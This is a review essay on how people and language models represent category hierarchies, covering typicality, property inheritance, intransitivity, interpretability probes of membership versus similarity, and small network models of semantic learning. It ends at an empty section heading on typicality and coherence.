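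In a default hierarchy, Peruvian ducks inherit webbed feet unless an entry overrides this, so the ratings shouldn't change. Connolly and colleagues took the drop as evidence that people don't, by default, pass a concept's typical properties on to phrases built from it. Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, replicated the effect and found that it depended on how typical the modifier was, but they interpreted it differently. Statements that people rated as likely without a modifier also tended to get high ratings with one, as default inheritance predicts if the modifier reduces people's confidence without cancelling the property.

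Jönsson and Hampton also asked people to justify their ratings. Some people reasoned about conversation, since nobody would normally mention Peru unless it made a difference. Others used what they knew about the particular kind of thing, or said they were unsure whether the property carried over. Only this uncertainty is clearly about inheritance, so the size of the modifier effect probably overstates how much people doubt that subtypes inherit properties.

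### Typicality in embeddings

If language models organised categories as people do, the vector for bird should be closer to the vector for robin than to the vector for penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) on more than 40 models, using human ratings from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Most of the models were language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, but some were older systems such as Word2Vec, which has one fixed vector per word.

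An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a piece of one. The static embedding is the vector that enters a model's first layer, and it is the same in every sentence. Shani and colleagues used the static embeddings and the activations at each later layer when the word appeared in the sentence "This is a ___." Where a model splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors for the pieces.

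They began with category boundaries. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the items into as many groups as there were human categories, putting items with nearby vectors together. Shani and colleagues then compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{M - E} .$$

*I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing an item's group in one sorting reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. *E* is the average value of *I* for random sortings with the same group sizes, and *M* is the value of *I* when the two sortings agree perfectly.

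Suppose the items are two birds and two fish, sorted into pairs. A sorting that matches the human categories shares 1 bit of information with them, enough to settle a choice between two options. A sorting that puts one bird and one fish in each group shares none. Only one of the three ways to split four animals into pairs matches the categories, so the average for a random sorting, *E*, is 1/3 bit. On a scale where random sortings average 0, the matching sorting scores (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1, and the mixed sorting scores (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

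The models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layer, though picking the best layer after seeing the scores slightly inflates the second number. All of them did better than chance. Size made little difference for English. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and was trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, as good as or better than next-word predictors a hundred times its size. Word2Vec's fixed vectors did about as well as many recent models at their best layer.

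The models did much worse on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues took the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the category's name, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then compared the resulting ranking of items with the human ranking. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The highest values, roughly 0.25 to 0.40, came from Word2Vec, GloVe (a similar system) and most of the models that, like BERT, learned to represent text rather than to continue it. Most next-word predictors were below 0.15 with static embeddings. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality than the static embeddings. Translating the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian didn't help.

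Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Part of their evidence is a score that adds the information a set of categories carries about the items to the average squared distance between each item and its category's mean vector. Lower is better, and groups made by k-means scored lower than human categories in every comparison. But k-means chooses its groups to keep that squared distance small, whereas people formed their categories without any knowledge of the model's vectors, so the human categories were very unlikely to score lower.

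The weak typicality correlations are more telling, but the test differs from Rosch and Mervis's. Rosch and Mervis scored each item by what it shared with the other members of the category, whereas Shani and colleagues compared each item with the category's name. Among people this makes little difference. When people rated the similarity of every pair of items in a category, with the name included as an item, the name ended up in the middle of the resulting map along with the most typical members. A language model might be different, because "bird" and "robin" occur in different kinds of sentence. The vector for "bird" could lie some way from those for all the particular birds. In that case the robin could still be near the centre of the group and the penguin near its edge without this test detecting it.

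### Typicality in active latents

A sparse autoencoder should make the comparison easier to interpret, because its latents often have a recognisable meaning. Bolik and colleagues repeated Shani's tests in August 2026 with latents in place of vectors. For two words with sets of active latents *A* and *B*, they calculated the Jaccard similarity,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

which is the number of latents the words share divided by the number that either activates. If "bird" and "robin" each activate 80 latents and share 40 of them, the similarity is 40/120, or one third. This is close in spirit to counting shared properties, so if latents corresponded to properties, typical members should overlap most with their category.

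In most categories, the rankings by latent overlap had close to zero correlation with human typicality ratings. The latents also recovered category boundaries slightly less well than the vectors they came from. The main results are for a small model, Gemma 3 270M, but Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters and in several types of SAE. The rankings matched the model's own cosine similarities better than they matched the human ratings, which suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the model.

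Some of the rest may come from the measure, Jaccard similarity, which ignores how strongly a latent is active. A latent that is strong for "robin" and barely above zero for "penguin" counts the same for both. Typicality is a matter of degree, so ignoring strength loses a lot of relevant information. The measure also compares members only with the name of the category, as Shani's test does.

Bolik and colleagues then looked at what happens to a noun's latents when adjectives come before it. They built 200 sequences that started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel." and added up to five adjectives for properties like colour, size and condition. In each sentence they recorded the latents that were active on the noun itself, and calculated the share of the original ones that had gone:

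$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|} ,$$

where $S_0$ is the set for the bare noun and $S_k$ the set after *k* adjectives. Typically 20–60% of the latents disappeared. The loss grew with the number of adjectives, and often with the depth of the layer.

SAEs don't have to lose latents in this way. Bolik and colleagues trained some on artificial activations made by adding known directions. When the SAE was wide enough, two features presented together activated nearly the same latents as the two presented separately. Real language models behave differently. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Most of these had dropped to around zero rather than to strongly negative values, so they seem to fade out rather than being actively suppressed. Absorption by more specific latents explains at most part of the loss, because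 SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way.

This loss of latents is only analogous to the modifier effect in people. In both, adding a harmless modifier weakens something associated with the noun, and adding more modifiers weakens it further. But the human effect is a drop in confidence about one particular property, such as webbed feet, while a lost latent may not stand for any property of shovels. Some latents may simply respond to the word before "shovel", which is "a" in one sentence and "yellow" in the other. The lost latents were also slightly harder to interpret, as measured by automated methods, than the ones that stayed. And the network may still treat a yellow shovel as having a handle, whichever latents are active.

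To test the analogy, a researcher could ask the model how likely it is that shovels, and then yellow shovels, have handles. If the two effects are related, the model's confidence should fall most for the phrases that lose the most latents. Typical modifiers should also remove fewer latents than untypical ones, just as they reduce people's confidence less.

### Other ways to read a model

These results come from bare words, which give a model little information about the intended meaning. "Bat" in "This is a bat." could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions instead. Each prompt paired some descriptions with the right words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to produce the matching word. Xu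 and colleagues used the activations from which the model predicted that word as its representation of the concept. The table compares Llama 3 70B with FastText, a system with fixed word vectors.

| Test against human judgements | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52% | 43% |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 91% | 78% |

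Guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and people agree with one another only about 68% of the time. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also used its representations to place objects on scales, such as animals by speed. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and scale.

The poor agreement in Shani's and Bolik's tests therefore can't mean that language models lack graded, human-like knowledge of categories. But none of Xu's tests measures typicality. The descriptions also help the model a good deal, since dictionary-style definitions often name the broader category, as in "a small bird that …". Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it produces ordinary text.

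A simpler approach is to ask the model for ratings, as Rosch asked people. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens and colleagues (2023) had the model rate how typical book descriptions were of their genres and politicians' tweets of their parties. Its ratings agreed with people's at least as well as the best earlier measure did, and that measure needed training on the data. High agreement would be harder to interpret for Rosch's own categories, because psychologists have written about robins and penguins for fifty years. A model could repeat what it has read without having anything like a typicality gradient in its vectors.

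Xu's representations would allow a test closer to Rosch and Mervis's than the category name does. To test categories, Xu and colleagues already compared each object with a prototype of its category. Ranking the birds by their distance from such a prototype, and comparing that ranking with people's typicality ratings, would show whether robins are near the centre and penguins near the edge.

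## Judgements about whether a new property passes from a category to its members

Researchers test inheritance with obscure or invented properties because people and language models may have stored familiar facts about particular kinds of bird. A person who learns that all birds have some property X has to work out whether robins have it, since nobody could have stored that fact about robins beforehand.

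Logic settles the answer:

$$\forall x\,(\text{bird}(x) \to X(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\text{robin}(x) \to \text{bird}(x)) \;\vdash\; \forall x\,(\text{robin}(x) \to X(x)) .$$

If every bird has X and every robin is a bird, then every robin has X. The same conclusion follows for penguins with equal certainty, whereas generalising from robins to penguins is always uncertain. If someone gives the premise that every bird has X a probability of 0.7, then the probability that all robins have X is at least 0.7, and so is the probability that all penguins do. The two probabilities can differ above 0.7, but they must be equal if the person fully accepts the premise.

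### Robins, penguins and stereos

*Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments that tested whether people reason this way. One argument was that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, and therefore all stereos do. Participants couldn't explain the properties, so they had little to reason from except the relation between the two categories.

Participants often failed to apply the rule that a category's members inherit its properties, even when they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. Their judgements tended to be proportional to the similarity between the two categories. Sloman found this for natural kinds, artefacts and social groups. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes the pattern for birds. People were more likely to extend a new property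 of birds to robins than to penguins, while agreeing that both are birds.

This is a more serious problem for the stored hierarchy than the differences in reaction time between typical and untypical members. A slower link to penguin would explain a slow answer, which can still be correct. But a property that passes down an is-a link should reach robin and penguin with the same certainty.

Sloman had earlier found that people think it a stronger argument that McIntosh apples have a property because apples do than because fruit does. Hampton (2012), in *Thinking Intuitively*, calls this the premise specificity effect. It resembles a distance effect, with confidence in place of time, because apples are one link from McIntosh apples in the hierarchy and fruit is two. But it is not clear support for the hierarchy, because the 1969 model predicts only slower answers, not less confident ones. Similarity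 also predicts the same order, since McIntosh apples are more similar to apples in general than to fruit in general.

Sloman concluded that people may not consult a stored taxonomy at all. They could instead compute how similar two categories are, and since most members resemble their category, they would usually appear to be inheriting properties. The results don't require such a strong conclusion. A person who used the taxonomy to decide whether a property carries over, and similarity to decide how confident to be, would also rate robins above penguins.

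### Car seats, chairs and furniture

The is-a links may be looser than the logic requires. If car seats are chairs and chairs are furniture, then car seats should be furniture. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) asked 20 students to judge separately, on a seven-point scale, whether 80 objects belonged to middle categories such as chair, bed and lamp, whether the objects were furniture, and whether the middle categories were kinds of furniture.

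Among students who accepted a middle category as furniture, 22% of judgements broke the chain by placing the object in the middle category but not in furniture. A second experiment with 22 students, eight general categories and 121 objects gave 21%. Hampton chose objects that seemed likely to break the chain, aiming for about a quarter, so these percentages show that breaks are easy to produce but not how often they happen in everyday thinking. Most breaks occurred on the same objects for different students.

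| Object | Middle category | General category | Students who accepted only the middle category |
|---|---|---|---|
| vulture | bird | pet | 17 of 17 |
| Big Ben | clock | furniture | 14 of 15 |
| chair lift | chair | furniture | 13 of 20 |
| car seat | chair | furniture | 10 of 20 |

The totals count only students who accepted the link between the two categories, such as "chairs are furniture".

One objection is that the middle word, such as "lamp", changes its meaning. A car headlamp may be a lamp in one sense, while only lamps in another sense are furniture. Hampton reasoned that if this were the whole explanation, students who didn't break the chain would use the furniture sense throughout and deny that a headlamp is a lamp. For the 44 objects that divided students most, students rejected the object from both categories 230 times, but also accepted it in both 232 times. Changes of meaning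 could therefore explain at most about half of the objects. They don't explain car seats, which eight of the other ten students considered both chairs and furniture.

Comparing properties easily explains breaks in transitivity. Chairs resemble other furniture in having legs and a place in the home, but car seats resemble chairs in having a back and being used for sitting. Because the shared properties differ, car seats may have little in common with furniture.

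A hierarchy could allow for this if each link had a strength and people accepted a chain only when the product of its strengths was high enough. For example, two links of strength 0.8 give 0.64, which would fall below a threshold of 0.7. Hampton objects that members would then always have to be less typical of a distant category than of a near one. People are faster to accept that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal, which suggests that this is not always true.

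### Does "all birds" mean every bird?

The vulture example also suggests a defence of Sloman's participants. Students who accepted that birds are pets can't have meant that every bird is a pet, because all of them denied that vultures are pets. They presumably took the statement as a generic, a general claim that allows exceptions, such as "ducks lay eggs". In the second experiment, students were no less confident in the links between categories when they rated them again after judging all the counterexamples.

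If people take "birds have X" in the same way, they are right to be less sure that penguins have X, because penguins are exceptions among birds in other respects and could be exceptions here too. They would then be reasoning sensibly from a weaker premise than the experimenter intended.

Sloman anticipated this and found that people failed to apply the rule even when the wording unambiguously covered every member. But wording that is unambiguous to a logician may not change how people understand a statement. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg found in 2011 that people can accept even "all ducks lay eggs", although only adult female ducks do. In an experiment that Hampton describes, Jönsson and Hampton asked people whether it was more likely that all lambs are friendly or that all dirty German lambs are. The first can't be more likely, because if it is true, the second must be too, yet 46% of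 people chose it. Another 50% said the two were equally likely, and 4% chose the second.

In *Generics as reflecting conceptual knowledge*, Hampton reports that people made the same error to about the same extent even when the statements began with stronger wording, "every single" or "100% of". *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* also concludes that universal quantifiers make little difference, but that the way an experimenter presents the material matters.

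The generic reading is therefore difficult to rule out, and Sloman's participants may have made fewer logical errors than they seem to have. But this reading doesn't support the strict hierarchy, because if people understand even "100% of sofas" as a remark about typical sofas, then what they know about a category doesn't pass unchanged to every member.

Other evidence suggests that people do use category membership when they have no reason to doubt it. Hampton, Passanisi and Jönsson asked people how likely it was that striped catfish have whiskers, have bones, and are fish. Adding "striped" lowered ratings equally for all three. But after a short text had established that striped catfish were a genuine kind of catfish, "striped" lowered ratings only for properties that could easily have been different, such as having whiskers. This would be expected if people inherit some properties confidently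 and others tentatively.

### Separating membership from similarity

Judgements about robins and penguins can't show whether people use a taxonomy, because both are birds. The best test includes animals that resemble birds but aren't birds. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the similarity scores below from human judgements. The last three columns give each account's predictions.

| New property of birds passes to | Bird? | Similarity to bird | Similarity only | Membership only | Both |
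|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagles | yes | 0.95 | very likely | certain | very likely |
| bees | no | 0.92 | very likely | no support | unlikely |
| penguins | yes | 0.82 | less likely than for bees | certain | fairly likely |
| cabinets | no | 0.08 | very unlikely | no support | very unlikely |

Sloman's participants never judged pairs like birds and bees, so no one has yet given people the full fourfold test. Rodriguez and colleagues gave it to language models and suggest running it with people. They expect that membership may determine whether people extend a property, while similarity may determine how strongly they do so, which would match the last column.

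The study used 1,281 objects in 44 categories from a collection of everyday things. For each category, it paired every member with a non-member, drawing half of the non-members from the most similar candidates and half from the least similar. This gave 4,032 pairs for each of two similarity measures. One measure used word-sense vectors that a language model had learned from text. The other used vectors fitted to human choices of the odd one out among three objects. For this second measure, a category's vector was the average of its members' vectors, so similarity to "bird" meant similarity to an average bird. This avoids the problem of comparing members with the category's name.

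Each prompt stated that one category was "daxable", a nonsense word, and asked whether another was too, with a yes or no answer. Rodriguez and colleagues measured

$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} ,$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word as its next output. They tested four models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. All four are small, and much more capable models have appeared since.

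Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which a model preferred "yes" for a member or "no" for a non-member. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.79 to 0.90 over both sets of pairs, and 0.79 to 0.85 on the set with human-derived similarity. The scores hardly changed when half the prompts used a different nonsense property. When the two halves of a question named different properties, such as "birds are daxable" and "robins have feps", the models preferred "no" in 83–98% of cases, so their answers didn't depend only on the two nouns.

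Similarity also affected the answers. Its correlation with the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68 for the human-derived measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for the word senses. These correlations cover members and non-members together, and members are usually more similar to their category, so part of the correlation reflects membership. Individual pairs show the two influences better. These are from the larger Gemma model, with human-derived similarity:

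| New property of garden tools passes to | Garden tool? | Similarity | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovels | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hoses | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spears | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Spears are more similar to garden tools than hoses are, but the model was less inclined to give them the property, so similarity alone can't explain its answers. Membership also doesn't fully explain them, because the model's preferences differed between shovels and hoses, and it narrowly preferred the wrong answer for spears. On average, the models tended to answer "yes" for members even when similarity was low. They seldom did so for similar non-members, except for Llama 3 when similarity was calculated with the human-derived measure.

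In these models, a new property reaches most members of a category immediately, as the strict hierarchy predicts, but it reaches them unevenly and sometimes spreads to things outside the category.

### Looking for membership inside the network

The answers don't show whether a model represents membership anywhere. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS is a form of activation patching (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025), in which a researcher replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another input and observes how the output changes.

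DAS starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, which here is that the model determines whether B is a kind of A, checks whether the two properties match, and answers "yes" if both are true. The researcher then looks for the part of the activations that encodes whether B is a kind of A.

Suppose one prompt, the base, asks whether a property of birds passes to chairs, and another, the source, asks whether a property of tools passes to hammers. The correct answers are "no" and "yes". The search then works as follows:

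1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same layer and word position.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*, which describes the same vectors using a new set of axes.
3. On some of the new axes, replace the base's values with the source's, and leave the rest alone.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the model finish.
5. Check the answer. If the chosen axes carry "B is a kind of A", the model should now answer "yes" about birds and chairs.

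With a mask *m* that is 1 on the replaced axes and 0 on the others, the new activation vector is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts *R* to make the answers in step 5 correct as often as possible, while the language model itself stays fixed. The original method requires the researcher to choose the number of axes. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns the mask too, with values between 0 and 1 during training.

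An example with two activations shows why the rotation matters. Suppose their sum represents membership and their difference represents something else. The base has activations (1, −1), with sum 0 and difference 2. The source has (1, 3), with sum 4 and difference −2. Copying the first activation from the source to the base changes nothing, because both are 1. Copying the second gives (1, 3), which changes both the sum and the difference. Rotating the axes to the sum and difference allows the sum to be replaced alone. This gives (3, 1), which changes membership but keeps the difference at 2.

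Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the hypothesis fits:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts}}{\text{all swaps tested}} .$$

The swaps use prompt pairs that were not part of the training. If every variable in the hypothesis scored 1, every intervention would have the same effect on the network as on the hypothesised algorithm, according to the general description of such methods in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

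Swaps had little success at the first noun but worked much better at the last token of the second, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. This makes sense because the models process text from left to right and can't relate the two nouns before they reach the second.

A trained rotation might also produce the right answers from a network that doesn't represent membership. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the rotation to produce "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was always lower, so the method was detecting something specific to the task.

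The swapped part may still contain something more basic than membership. In the study that introduced DAS, a network's apparent representation of whether one word entails another scored perfectly, but it turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. Copying only the second noun is unlikely to explain the results here, because moving "hammers" into the question about birds would leave the answer at "no", whereas the hypothesis predicts "yes". But the swapped part could contain information about both nouns.

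### What "entangled" means

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested their learned swaps only on hard pairs, where judging by similarity gives the wrong answer. These were members with low similarity to their category, like hoses, and non-members with high similarity, like spears. The table uses the human-derived measure of similarity throughout.

| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity | Correlation with similarity | Interchange accuracy, all kinds of pair | Interchange accuracy, hard pairs |
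|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

If the swapped part of the activations encoded only membership, and the rest of the network used it without error, accuracy should be as high on hard pairs as on the others. If it encoded only similarity, accuracy on hard pairs should be at most about 50%, since any similarity threshold that accepts the hoses also accepts the spears. The results fall between these predictions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled, so a swap meant to change only whether B is a kind of A also changes how similar the two seem.

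The evidence is weaker for the further claim that similarity and category membership are fundamentally inseparable. In the set with human-derived similarity, similarity pointed to the right answer for about two thirds of the test items (671 of 1,018), and the training items came from the same pool. A rotation that picked up both similarity and membership could therefore have done better in training than one that picked up membership alone, even if the network represents the two separately.

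The other similarity measure fits this explanation. Word-sense similarity predicted the right answer for only 536 of 1,018 items, close to chance, and accuracy fell much less on hard pairs, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85. The drop could also be smaller because word-sense similarity is a poorer measure of the kind of similarity that affects these models. Training on equal numbers of easy and hard pairs would help decide between these explanations.

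In another experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the rotation only on pairs where similarity and membership agreed. Accuracy on hard pairs then dropped substantially in every model and at every position. When the training examples don't distinguish similarity from membership, the method tends to find similarity. Someone who labels a direction "is a kind of bird" after testing it only on robins and cabinets could also be mistaking similarity for membership, and would need to test it on penguins and bees.

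### Parents and children in reverse

An is-a relation runs in one direction, since every robin is a bird but most birds aren't robins. A model could score well on taxonomic sensitivity by detecting only that robins and birds belong together. To test whether the models' answers depended on direction, Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the member pairs, asking whether a property of robins passes to birds. The share of cases in which the models switched from "yes" to "no" ranged from only 24% for the smaller Gemma to 49% for the larger.

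A "yes" to the reversed question isn't necessarily a mistake, since a property of robins may well be common to birds. The result also depends on the prompt, as the smaller Gemma switched in 55% of cases with different wording and formatting. Still, the result means that high taxonomic sensitivity is weak evidence for a directed relation from parent to child.

Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had turned "no" into "yes" and repeated them with the nouns in both prompts reversed. Swaps at the last piece of the second noun still produced "yes" in only 7–8% of cases in the larger Gemma, but in 71–77% in the smaller one. The larger model's representation at that point therefore seems to depend on which category is the parent, while the smaller model's mostly doesn't, at least with the original prompt.

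None of these tests checks for a distance effect. A language model uses the same number of layers to compute each word, so more levels between two categories wouldn't delay its next word as they would a person's answer. They might instead lower the probability of "yes", or make membership detectable only at a later layer. The materials already include nested categories, with cats listed under both mammals and animals, but a comparison of near and distant pairs would have to match them for similarity to avoid the problem with apples and fruit.

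Networks like Rogers and McClelland's model of semantic memory give no reason to expect the effect. Murphy and colleagues point out that in this model, the same internal pattern activates both specific and general names, and no links connect one name to another. Such a network could even classify a penguin as an animal more readily than as a bird, if the penguin's properties overlap more with those of a typical animal than with those of a typical bird.

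## Overlapping properties: how a small network learns a taxonomy without storing one

In the distributed view, concepts are overlapping patterns of activity, so "bird" and "animal" need no separate entries. A general concept is whatever a group of similar patterns have in common. If a property depends on this common part, the network will produce it for every member of the group, including new ones.

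The psychologists who developed this view argue that a network forms the patterns by learning which properties go with which things.

### Shared and distinguishing properties

Property norms record the properties people associate with concepts. Ken McRae and colleagues published a widely used set in 2005. About 725 people listed properties of 541 familiar things, some living (dog) and some not (chair). The researchers kept a property if several people had listed it for the same concept, and scored it by how many people listed it.

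A simple measure of how well a property picks out one concept is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of concepts that have it. McRae and colleagues call a property distinguishing if only one or two concepts in the norms have it. Distinguishing properties separate things that shared properties group together. Shared properties also occur in clusters. For example, things with feathers usually have wings and beaks too. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland call this coherent covariation, and in their account it creates the general concepts.

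Norms leave out some of what people know. Conrad found that hardly anyone lists "has skin" for canary, so raw norms underweight the properties that all animals share. The networks described below learned from tables that researchers wrote by hand, which included those properties. This makes the top of the taxonomy easier to learn than it would be from raw norms.

### Rumelhart's network

Around 1990 the psychologist David Rumelhart trained a small network on the contents of a Quillian-style tree. Rogers and McClelland made the network central to their 2004 account of semantic memory. One group of input units represents eight items: canary, robin, salmon, sunfish, oak, pine, rose and daisy. Another represents four relations: ISA, IS, CAN and HAS. The output units represent the possible completions of a sentence, such as "fly", "wings", "yellow" and "bird".

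A researcher asks the network what a canary can do by switching on the units for canary and CAN. The canary unit activates eight representation units, whose activity forms the network's internal pattern for canary. Another hidden layer combines that pattern with the relation CAN and activates the outputs. The correct outputs are grow, move, fly and sing.

The connection weights start small and random, so at first every item produces nearly the same weak pattern. After each example, the learning procedure compares the outputs with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over hundreds of passes through the examples, the internal patterns separate in stages, first plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. The answers become reliable in the same order, with "a canary can grow" before "a canary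 can sing".

Some of the examples state part of the taxonomy, such as "a canary is a bird", but the patterns separate in the same order without these ISA sentences. Even when they are included, "bird" is only another output, and no connection runs from it to "wings".

Rumelhart then tested inheritance. He added an input unit for sparrow, with all its weights at zero, and trained the network on one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. Only the weights from the sparrow unit to the representation units could change. The sparrow's pattern ended up close to those of robin and canary. When he asked about its other properties, the network activated grow, move, fly, skin, wings and feathers, none of which it had learned for sparrows. It activated properties that only some birds have at intermediate strength, and properties that no animal has very weakly.

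Adding a link from sparrow to bird in a Quillian network would also produce the inference that sparrows have wings. In Rumelhart's network, that inference comes from where the sparrow's pattern lies among the other patterns, so the network's taxonomy is a geometric hierarchy with no stored links.

### Splitting a table into modes

Rumelhart's simulation shows that the broad distinctions come first but not why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the reason for a simpler network. It has no relation inputs, and its units are linear, meaning that each one simply adds up its weighted inputs. An item *x* passes through one matrix of weights to the hidden layer and through another to the outputs:

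$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h = W_2 W_1 x .$$

Their four example items, with seven properties, are enough to follow the whole calculation:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition rewrites any such table *M* as a sum of simpler tables, called modes:

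$$M = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top} .$$

In each mode, $v_\alpha$ gives every item a position on some dimension and $u_\alpha$ gives every property a weight on it. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the mode. This table has four modes:

| Mode | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all living things | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
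| animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The strength of each mode is the square root of a total found by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, shares two with its closest relative, and shares one with each of the other two items. For the first mode, the counts add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the mode that separates animals from plants, the counts for items on the other side are subtracted, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the mode that separates canary from salmon, the total is 3 − 2 = 1.

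Adding the modes together recovers every cell. For "a canary flies", the first two modes contribute ¼ each and the third contributes ½, for a total of 1. For "a salmon flies", the third contributes −½ and the total is 0. With only the first two modes, both totals would be ½, a reasonable guess for an animal if half of all known animals fly.

### Why the broad distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the network learns each mode independently of the others. Its weights must start small, learning must be slow, and the inputs must be uncorrelated, as they are when every item has its own input unit. If *a* is the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, then

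$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0} ,$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and τ is a time constant that sets the pace. The factor *a* appears because there are two layers. The correction to each layer's weights is multiplied by the weights of the other layer, and while both are tiny, hardly anything changes. As they grow, so do the corrections, until the mode approaches its full strength and the error runs out. The curve is therefore S-shaped, with a long wait followed by a fast rise.

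Suppose a mode starts at a small value ε. Setting *a* to *s* − ε and solving for the time gives, very nearly,

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon} .$$

The network learns a stronger mode sooner, because dividing by *s* affects the time far more than the logarithm does. With ε = 0.01, it learns what all living things share by about 2.1τ, the difference between animals and plants by 3.0τ, and the two finest distinctions by 4.6τ. With one input unit per item, τ is one divided by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 these times are about 211, 298 and 461 passes through the four items.

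The same equations give the network's answers along the way, where 1 means that it fully ascribes the property and 0 that it doesn't:

| Output | 1τ | 2τ | 3τ | 4.6τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary grows | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| canary moves | 0.29 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| canary flies | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| salmon flies | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The values in the last row rise and then fall, although no example showed a flying salmon. By 2τ the network has learned most of what separates animals from plants but only a third of what separates canaries from salmon, so part of the canary's flying carries over to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from seeing worms.

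In a network with a single layer of weights, the contributions to "a salmon flies" always cancel, because every mode is complete to the same fraction at any moment ($1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ if the weights start at zero). For the same reason, the network learns broad and fine distinctions together. It can still end up with exactly the same answers as a deeper network, so coarse-to-fine learning depends on depth even when depth adds nothing to what a network can represent.

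The order in which the network learns distinctions also depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues modelled hierarchical data as properties passed down an evolutionary tree, each with a small chance of changing on every branch, and proved that broader splits then have larger singular values. But if we delete the rows for moving and roots from the table above, an animal has no more in common with the other animal than with a plant. The split between animals and plants then has a strength of 1, like the finer distinctions, and the network no longer learns it earlier. Items arranged in a ring would produce wave-like modes instead of a tree, and a property such as being male cuts across the tree.

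### Typicality and coherence

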